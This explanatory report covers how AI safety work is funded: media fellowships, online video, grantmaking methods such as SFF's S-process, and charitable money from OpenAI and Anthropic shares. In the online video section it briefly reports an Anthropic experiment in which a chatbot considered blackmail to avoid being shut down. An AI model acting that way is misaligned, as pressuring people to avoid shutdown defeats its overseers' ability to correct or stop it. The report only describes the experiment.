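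Tarbell also selects the fellows. Newsrooms can edit out a reporter's bias, but they have less control over who applies. In the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell said it judges applicants on journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Yet an earlier recruitment notice described the ideal applicant as someone concerned about the risks of advanced AI. In the following year's notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, Tarbell asked instead for people "thinking deeply" about AI's implications, but still presented journalism as a way to lead public debate and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

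Disclosure to readers has been the weak point. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, was one of Tarbell's funders. Tani reported that NBC then added a note about the connection. OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, although the institute's recorded gifts come to only $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's income. The complaint did not show that the story was wrong. Tani also found that fellows had written favourably about AI and critically about Anthropic, which would be surprising if Tarbell were an arm of the safety movement.

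*Transformer*, a Tarbell newsletter on AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient but gives funders no part in its coverage, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, after OpenAI staff protested. Hashim and Irwin, writing in *Transformer*, say the newsletter's reporting helped to cause the protests. Curi confirms that the protests were part of the reason for the withdrawal, though not the initial cause.

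### Online video

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays established presenters instead. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

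Funders' control over content varies. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for video makers, required 60% of their output during it to be about AI's effects on society, but either job losses or extinction would count. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone.

Video is the only one of these methods with a published measure of value for money. In Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch multiplied viewing minutes by three scores, for the quality of the audience, the accuracy of the message and its fit with the aims of AI safety, then divided by the cost. In an invented example, a $10,000 video watched for 2 million minutes would get 200 minutes per dollar before scoring, and 72 after scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The viewing figures come from YouTube,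 but the scores are judgements, and halving any one of them halves the result.

Mox's pitch for a three-month fellowship for 20 video makers used an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. At that rate, the Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month would buy 200,000 hours of viewing. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if donors want people to act. Judging videos by viewing time also rewards alarm. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

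### The charge of a coordinated campaign

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She found hundreds of them and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

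Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that funding is concentrated. Weiss-Blatt also pointed out, in a review of a film about AI, that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The New Orleans meeting was another effort at coordination, meant to get different groups to support a common text.

Sharing donors can make groups more alike, but they still disagree about what to do. Some want a ban on superintelligence, while Open Philanthropy also funded technical work on making AI systems safe. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested.

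Sacks also said the money paid for propaganda, which Weiss-Blatt's total did not establish. In 2025 Weiss-Blatt estimated that donors had spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk, which include technical research as well as advocacy. A grant to study how neural networks learn does not pay for propaganda, even if the donor hopes the findings will alarm people.

Her map of October 2026, "Nearly $3 Billion", raised the total to $2.879 billion. It combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future money, which should not be read as one sum:

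- **Past grants** are the best evidence of the movement's size, but they mix laboratory research with lobbying and media work.
- **Transfers** move money that donors have already given, as the Future of Life Institute probably did with much of Buterin's gift. Adding them to the original gifts counts the same dollars again.
- **Projections** may never come true. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's fund said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. It had committed only about $160 million by September, shortly before his businesses collapsed.

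The jump from the earlier total is itself a reason to treat the new one with caution. If the 2025 figure was close to $1 billion, the map's total grew by almost $1.9 billion in under a year, more than four times Coefficient's estimated giving to AI safety in all of 2025. New grants are unlikely to account for most of such an increase, though the 2025 figure was a minimum, so the true rise may have been smaller.

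### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of the donors say that the grants are public. This is largely true of the biggest funders, and outsiders can map the movement only because of those public records. But a grants database does little to inform someone reading a news story. NBC's readers learned of the Future of Life Institute's connection only after OpenAI complained, and people at the New Orleans meeting did not know the full guest list beforehand. Disclosure answers the charge of a "shadow network" well, and better than it answers the charge that audiences don't know who is paying.

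Industry also pays for persuasion. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. OpenAI has supported journalism too, but its programme helps newsrooms use AI rather than investigate it. The company doubled its support in September 2026 with another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its products, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

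In elections, however, the safety side no longer lags in spending. Its groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October, Curi reported, while Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million. Neither total covers all the money on its side. Anthropic backs one of the safety groups, so the contest was partly between AI companies. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the subject and drawn attention away from civil rights.

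The best-supported reply is that people would worry about AI even without these groups. In a 2017 European Union survey, years before the campaigns aimed at a mass audience, 88% of respondents said robots and AI needed careful management. The Seismic Foundation, whose staff are former marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. If donors had created the public's fears, people should rank existential risk, the donors' main concern, highest.

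The opposition also extends beyond the donors' network. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes critics from Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders who worry that the ultrawealthy will take the profits while working people bear the costs. In July 2026, more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed a statement asking the White House to slow their employers down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026). Many of them may have ties to effective altruism, but they also see the technology firsthand.

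Sacks's own polling figures do not support his conclusion that a propaganda effort turned Americans against AI. He noted that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which carried the same figures, put the Netherlands at 36% and Canada at 40%. It also found that the American share had risen by four percentage points since 2022. The donors' campaigns may have made existential risk more familiar and given politicians words for it, but if they had turned Americans against AI, that share should have fallen.

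## How philanthropic grantmakers choose what to fund

Grantmakers in AI safety find the people and projects they support in four main ways. Some employ staff to look for them. Some publish a request for proposals and choose among the replies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, has outside evaluators score applications, and a computer program turns the scores into suggested grants. Others give small sums quickly, usually by letting one person decide. Many funders use more than one of these methods.

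### Who gives how much

The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the funder bulletin that Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, updated on 1 November 2026. Many are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Main way of finding grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Staff search |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No route for applications |
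| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Staff search, mainly for other donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Staff search |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Staff search |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Outside evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Outside evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Staff search |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Requests for proposals |
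| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Fast grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Rolling applications |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Regranting |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Rolling applications |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 | |

About 72% of the money in 2025 therefore came through Coefficient, though the true share could be several points higher or lower. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public lists of grants, one of which, worth $85 million, covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Without that list, Coefficient's share would be 67%. But Coefficient does not publish every grant. It says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, while its main AI fund shows only $324 million.

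The other rows have similar problems. SFF also funds work on subjects such as biosecurity and longevity, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI part of its total at about $29 million. Some dollars also appear twice because, for example, Coefficient supports BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

The forecasts for 2026 are even rougher. They would put Coefficient's share at 54%, but its $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not just AI. If, hypothetically, $700 million of that went to AI, the share would be 45%. Even then, the field might depend almost as much on Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, because he has started giving through other grantmakers too, including funding $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants.

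Funders that mainly look for grantees themselves, including Coefficient, gave about $514 million in 2025, or 91% of the total. About 6% went through SFF's procedure, the most elaborate of the four.

### Staff who look for grantees

Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research. Of its 119 people who work on grants, 43 are on teams that focus on AI. Its two lists show 232 grants for 2025, averaging almost $1.8 million, though grants have ranged from $12,000 to the $160 million for Resolution.

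This method lets a funder start with a gap in the field and look for someone to fill it. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff used *Project Tailwind* to list projects they wanted to exist and invite founders to come forward. A new organisation could get $200,000 to $2 million to start, and one ready to expand could get $20 million to $200 million or more. Staff can also negotiate terms, as they did when they made part of Resolution's grant conditional.

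The weakness is that staff may not consider good researchers they have never heard of. Coefficient takes applications for some kinds of work, including training programmes and events, but Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals it receives. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has no open application. It has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with roughly one full-time employee, so its choices depend heavily on whom that person knows.

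Coefficient also invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, which could give it a financial interest in the policies it pays people to study. In October 2026 it said that by default it would donate its shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

A funder this large affects how smaller ones choose. Suppose an institute needs $2 million and Coefficient would pay all of it. If SFF gives the institute $500,000, Coefficient can cut its own grant to $1.5 million, and the institute is no better off. SFF's gift has in effect gone to whatever Coefficient does with the $500,000 it saved. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of SFF's evaluators complained that colleagues paid too little attention to this. The evaluator added that Coefficient's main donors are often happy for other funders to skip groups the donors fully fund and to support projects the donors have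 turned down.

### Requests for proposals

A funder that issues a request for proposals lets people it doesn't know compete for grants, but it still chooses the subjects. In 2025 Coefficient offered $40 million for projects in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. Even if it paid out the full amount that year, staff-led funders chose the recipients of 84% of the year's money in other ways.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, relies on such calls and mainly supports academics. In its first AI safety round, it awarded a little over $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. It held three more competitions in 2026, including a joint call with Google DeepMind and others that offered up to $10 million for work on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Applicants to that call could request up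 to $300,000 in the lower tier or between $300,000 and $1 million in the higher tier.

Astralis and Macroscopic also opened a competition that year, although neither normally wants unsolicited proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis estimated that an applicant with a project in mind would need less than an hour to complete the first form.

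Short application forms matter because most applicants are rejected. In 2026, 581 applicants entered a $1 million competition run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, and 33 won, receiving about $30,000 on average. If each of the 548 unsuccessful applicants had spent four hours on the form (a hypothetical figure), the total would exceed a year of full-time work for one person.

Funders also treat their own published deadlines less strictly than the ones they set for applicants. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in two of its 2026 competitions by the end of the summer but had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, which may have contributed to the delay.

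### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". In each round the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, according to its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The recommenders are part-time outsiders, who in 2025 included an AI newsletter writer, university researchers and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

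For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do, rather than just proposing a sum. The curve normally falls as the grant grows, because the first $100,000 might keep a group from closing and the tenth $100,000 might pay for nicer offices. A computer program then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time assigning some money to the applicant for which that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The evaluators discuss the results, redraw their curves and run the program again until the last meeting.

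The table shows an invented round in which two evaluators, Ana and Ben, score the first, second and third $100,000 for each of three applicants.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 3 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Policy group | 6, 5, 1 | 8, 4, 1 |
| Theory project | 9, 7, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose the funder trusts them equally and lets each assign $300,000, in steps of $100,000. Ana goes first and picks the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben values the laboratory's next $100,000 at only 7, so he picks the policy group, which he values at 8. Ana then picks the theory project (9), Ben the laboratory (7), Ana the theory project again (7) and Ben the laboratory again (5). The laboratory gets $300,000 in total, the theory project $200,000 and the policy group $100,000.

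Ben thinks the theory project is worthless, but he cannot stop Ana from spending her share on it. If both had needed to agree, the project would have received nothing. If the program had used the average of their scores, the project would have received $100,000. The order of turns also matters when the steps are this large. If Ben had gone first, each applicant would have received $200,000. Smaller steps reduce this effect.

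The funder still controls how much money each evaluator can assign, by drawing similar curves for the evaluators. If he had let Ana assign only $100,000 and Ben $500,000, Ana would have used her only turn on the laboratory and the theory project would have received nothing. Funders can also change the final amounts or make grants that no evaluator suggested.

Ana could do slightly better by lying. If she scored the laboratory at zero, Ben would give it $200,000. She could then give the policy group another $100,000 and still give the theory project $200,000. By her true scores, that outcome is worth 43 points, compared with 41 if she is honest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who has taken part in four SFF rounds, accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that they cannot do it without being obvious, which defeats the purpose.

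The invented result agrees with SFF's stated aim of favouring projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. Similar splits occur in real rounds. In 2025 SFF divided its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and Freedom and Fairness Tracks of three each. The Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research group that studies intelligence in biological and social systems, while the Main Track recommended $12,000, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). MIRI received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track, but this example is less clear because MIRI's president sat on the Main Track and may have stayed out of the decision. The published figures combine the evaluators on each track, so they don't show whether one Freedom Track evaluator or all three wanted a grant.

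Evaluators who strongly object to a grant can say so in public, and SFF then marks the grant with an asterisk. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks and still received a recommendation for $667,000.

SFF does give some weight to the average view, by averaging all the real evaluators' curves to create an artificial evaluator and giving it a share of the money. In 2025 this "Synthetic Mean Recommender" assigned $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. It gave FAR.AI $676,000, far more than the three tracks of real evaluators gave it combined.

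The curves remain useful after the round ends because they show other donors where more money would go, which an ordinary foundation's list of grants does not. SFF ran its program again with the 2025 curves and larger budgets. The testing group METR would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

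SFF also tries to draw in other donors through matching pledges, which it pays only if someone else gives too. These made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, including most of the amount recommended for MIRI. Groups that accepted such a pledge got a higher score because the program also counted the effect of the outside money, but they took on the risk of not finding that money.

### Regranting and fast grants

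Careful evaluation makes little sense for small grants. In a hypothetical case, if an expert who charges $100 an hour spent ten hours on an application, the review would cost $1,000. That would be about a third of BlueDot's average rapid grant, which is just under $3,000, but less than 0.1% of Coefficient's average grant.

BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, has made 1,181 rapid grants, nearly all of them in 2026. Applicants can ask for up to $20,000 for a project, an event or travel, and the form takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot also gives larger grants to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time. In September 2026 Coefficient closed its own programme for such people and gave BlueDot a grant to run it. Coefficient still provides the money, but BlueDot's staff now choose who gets it.

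Manifund relies on regranting. Applicants post proposals publicly, and regrantors with their own budgets can fund them without a committee's approval. The platform moved about $7 million to roughly 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, with only about two full-time staff.

SFF has about 40 regrantors, called speculators, with budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. They can approve a "speculation grant" long before a round ends. If the evaluators later recommend a larger amount, SFF pays the difference. If they recommend less, the applicant keeps the full speculation grant. The two amounts can differ widely. In 2023 speculators gave $885,000 to MATS, which trains new safety researchers. Evaluators in the S-process later recommended $48,000, and a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended about $298,000.

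Winning a speculation grant is also the only way for an applicant to guarantee a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one. A single supporter can therefore both get a project into the round and get it funded at the end.

Speed varies widely between programmes.

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
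| BlueDot's rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot's career grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| Astralis and Macroscopic's 2026 call | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Within 8 weeks (promised) |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks (stated, but currently longer) |
| Coefficient's call for training and events | Varies | Within 3 months (promised) |
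| SFF's 2026 main round | $549,000 on average | 5 months |

### The disputed 2026 round

SFF recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants in its main round of 2026, far more than the $14 million to $28 million it had told applicants to expect. Tallinn is paying for $34.10 million and Moskovitz for the rest. SFF had exceeded its estimates before, as in the first half of 2023, when it expected $10 million and distributed $21 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The split between tracks in 2026 differed even more from SFF's plans. The Freedom Track, for which SFF had planned $2 million to $4 million, assigned $31.22 million, more than twice as much as the Main Track.

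These totals are hard to predict because the funders decide the budget, and each evaluator's share of it, only at the end. This keeps the funders in control, but applicants cannot sensibly plan hiring around an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of eight.

The evaluators were also short of time. They had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF had told them to expect 30 hours of work, which would allow nine minutes per proposal and no time for meetings. *SFF is very suboptimal* was written by an evaluator who did not read a single application in full. Mowshowitz, who was broadly positive about the process, wrote that it "was clearly breaking down" under the load.

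*SFF is very suboptimal* also describes evaluators whose curves did not match their opinions. One had drawn curves under which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of them when the author objected. An evaluator who thought they might be the person described replied that the limit had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism. The S-process depends on these curves, so evaluators who do not understand them can misdirect large sums without noticing.

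Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the fund, answered some of the complaints. It said evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the rest. Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some groups did not have to wait until September. SFC also warned that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. Careless applications are a real problem, but they don't excuse the software faults, which SFC partly admitted.

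Even the critic thought the grants would be reasonably good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same money. That was a guess made before the funders had decided, and nobody has measured whether it was right.

The more serious dispute was about who could block a grant. SFC asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose possible harms were being debated. It first told speculators and evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. It later said that this was a mistake and that the panel only gave advice, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026).

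SFC claims the right to refuse to pass on a grant, and has used it. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go through. SFC said it did not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

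This changes the S-process considerably. In the invented example, Ben could not stop Ana from funding the theory project, but under the 2026 rules SFC could. Such a power makes sense, because a method that lets one enthusiast fund almost anything will sometimes fund something harmful. But SFC set up the panel the same year it used it, so applicants could not have known the rules in advance.

The panel's members know the field well, but they also had a possible conflict of interest because they may compete for money with the groups they were judging. SFC chose organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and it has named only four of the nine. Three of those four had received SFF recommendations in 2025: $919,000 for FAR.AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety. SFC shows each organisation's answers only to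 its own staff and the funders.

SFF published the round's results on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because he had made public statements that it called contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant. By mid-October, other revisions had helped reduce the round's total by about $1.4 million.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

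The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, gave small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them too small for Coefficient's staff to seek out. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the fund at the time, it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, about 20 a month, and usually answered applicants within about a month. It made 20 grants in all of 2025.

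The fund closed in August 2026. Its departing managers attributed this partly to friction within the institution over grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. The fund was part of a larger charity, and charities find these grants harder to make than donations to other charities. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had similar troubles, as its host's administration held the work back rather than a shortage of donors.

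Of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, the managers set aside some $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and about $900,000 to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that funders should make small early grants quickly and expect most of them to achieve little, because a rare success can make up for the rest. By 1 November the new fund had published no grants. BlueDot and Manifund now serve many of the same people, so the closure probably did less damage than it would have in 2022, when the field had fewer sources of small grants.

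### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, a former Long-Term Future Fund manager who helped develop the S-process, started a rival to SFF in July 2026. His platform, Lightcone Commons, also uses curves and outside evaluators, but any donor likely to give at least $50,000 in a round can join. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their subjects, which should help avoid the overload seen at SFF. Applicants answer four questions.

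Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) also sets out a rule for sharing costs. Donors often prefer to wait, because if someone else pays for a project they like, they can spend their own money on something else. Under Habryka's rule, donors who want the same project split the bill in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $4 million in the round and another $1 million. The larger donor wants a project to have $100,000, and the smaller donor wants it to have $150,000. The larger donor pays $80,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller donor pays $20,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

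Nobody on the platform can veto another donor's grant. Habryka can refuse to send money through his own organisation, but the donor can then send it directly. The lack of a veto avoids the quarrel over SFC's panel but also removes a check on harmful projects.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors let them direct, so one who directs $10 million makes $200,000. SFF's critics had complained of too much work in too little time, and the fee should let evaluators spend longer on the work. But the fee also gives them a financial reason to recommend what large donors already like. Habryka lets donors read the evaluations and watch the debates between evaluators, but a donor may not notice when an evaluator is telling them what they want to hear.

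Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by November the platform's estimate had risen to about $45 million. The platform had promised results by 23 October and had published none by 1 November, though the Lightcone Commons website later announced that the grants had been decided. Habryka wants to move to monthly rounds, which would cut the wait for an answer from months to weeks, but most applicants would still be asking familiar donors for money. In the launch plan, Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million that funders had tentatively offered.

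## How the wealth of AI companies becomes charitable money

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have given much of the money for AI safety so far, made their first fortunes at Facebook and Skype. Most of the next wave of funding will come from shares in the AI companies themselves. Before a research institute receives any of this money, the owner has to give the shares away, someone has to sell them, and a grantmaker has to award the proceeds. Any of these steps can take years.

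### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a company, restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The foundation still controls the company and can appoint its board.

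The OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Both figures are estimates, and the foundation would probably get less if it tried to sell everything at once.

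The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is 0.025% of its assets, or about $1 for every $4,000. Comparing its giving that year with its assets is slightly unfair, because the foundation had held its stake in the new form for only about two months.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't seem to have to pay out a minimum amount yet, because the 5% rule applies to private foundations. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that the OpenAI Foundation was still a public charity in July 2026, but he suspected that it would eventually become a private foundation. At the 2025 valuation, it would then have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, about 200 times what it gave in 2025.

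When OpenAI restructured, it announced that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion, about 15% of its assets, to health research and technical work on "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks. It gave no deadline. The foundation later pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, and at that pace the full commitment would take 25 years.

Even the $1 billion might not reach working charities that quickly. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy, pointed out in the same discussion that the foundation could legally meet its pledge by paying into a donor-advised fund. Berger suspected that the foundation would say it was not allowed to do that.

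One large set of grants in 2026 had little to do with safety. In October the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The recipients provide community services, run arts organisations or publish local news. The Nashville Jazz Workshop, for example, plans to make its concert archive searchable. Recipients can spend the money as they like and do not have to use OpenAI's products.

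The OpenAI Foundation places safety research under AI Resilience, one of three programmes listed on its website. The others cover life sciences and civil society. Manifund forecast that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That would be a quarter of the foundation's pledge for the year and about 0.15% of its assets, but enough to make it the field's second-largest funder.

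In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had won one of the grants Elon Musk paid for in 2015, joined the foundation's board. He knows the research well and could help the foundation choose good projects. But the foundation also chooses the directors of the company whose models many of those projects would study.

### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. According to Canelakes's Fortune article *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and reached a value of about $1.5 trillion. Charitable money could come from a company fund, employees' pledges that the company matches, and the founders.

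The table gives the value of each at the listing price and three trading days later. The figures for employees and the match are scaled from TechCrunch's estimates, which assumed $95 a share. The founders' figure comes from an Associated Press estimate at $83 a share.

| Source | At $83 | At $87.64 | What could delay or stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70.3 billion | $74.2 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable |
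| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | about $21 billion | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match | about $46 billion | about $49 billion | It depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | about $118 billion | The founders can change their minds |

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company as of June 2026, into the Public Benefit Fund. A $1 change in the share price therefore changes their value by about $847 million. The fund's shares were worth $94.4 billion when trading opened at $111.50 and $74.2 billion at the end of the third day. The drop of about $20 billion was almost 50 times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

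The fund can also grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% from a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the listing price. If the price rose by 50%, to $124.50 a share, the original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the company some $2.25 trillion. If the board then added the 2%, the fund would gain another $45 billion, making it more than twice as large as before the rise.

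The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this structure allows switching between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and payments directly to groups of people. No charity's trustees control the shares, and the 5% payout rule does not apply. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving, though in 2026 it gave $40 million from other money to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

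AI safety may not be the fund's main purpose. Anthropic gives helping workers displaced by AI as an example of a possible use, and says its own safety research will stay inside the company. Other shareholders bear part of the cost of Anthropic's charitable giving. The company recorded the giving as an expense even though no cash left the company, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

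About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who pledged 1,000 shares would direct 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the listing price. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1.

The employees' money could become available before the founders', but most employee shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. The employees' lock-up lasts up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, and could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, until 18 November 2027, and could end sooner, after the third-quarter results. The founders may also be able to sell some shares around the 180-day mark.

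All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged 80% of their shares in the company, but its filing for the listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts one founder's holding at $23.3 billion, so his pledge alone would be about $18.6 billion.

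The value of these pledges depends almost entirely on the share price. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* By November they were worth about three times as much, though the founders had not promised a larger share of their wealth.

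Even after a company pledges a fixed sum, the money can stall before it reaches charities. In November Anthropic promised $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for local nonprofits. The first grants, to a food bank and three other groups, totaled $500,000, or 1% of the pledge.

### How much will donors give each year?

Nan Ransohoff, who led climate work at the payments company Stripe, wrote an essay in spring 2026 that set off much of the debate about this money. She estimated that the money could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*. The top of that range is about a sixth of all American charitable giving.

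Berger thought her figures reasonable as rough estimates. In July he put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, and he did not think it crazy to assume that they would spend 10% of that a year. That would be $40 billion a year, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He stressed that both numbers were very uncertain. Even $40 billion would be less than a tenth of what the United States already gives to charity each year.

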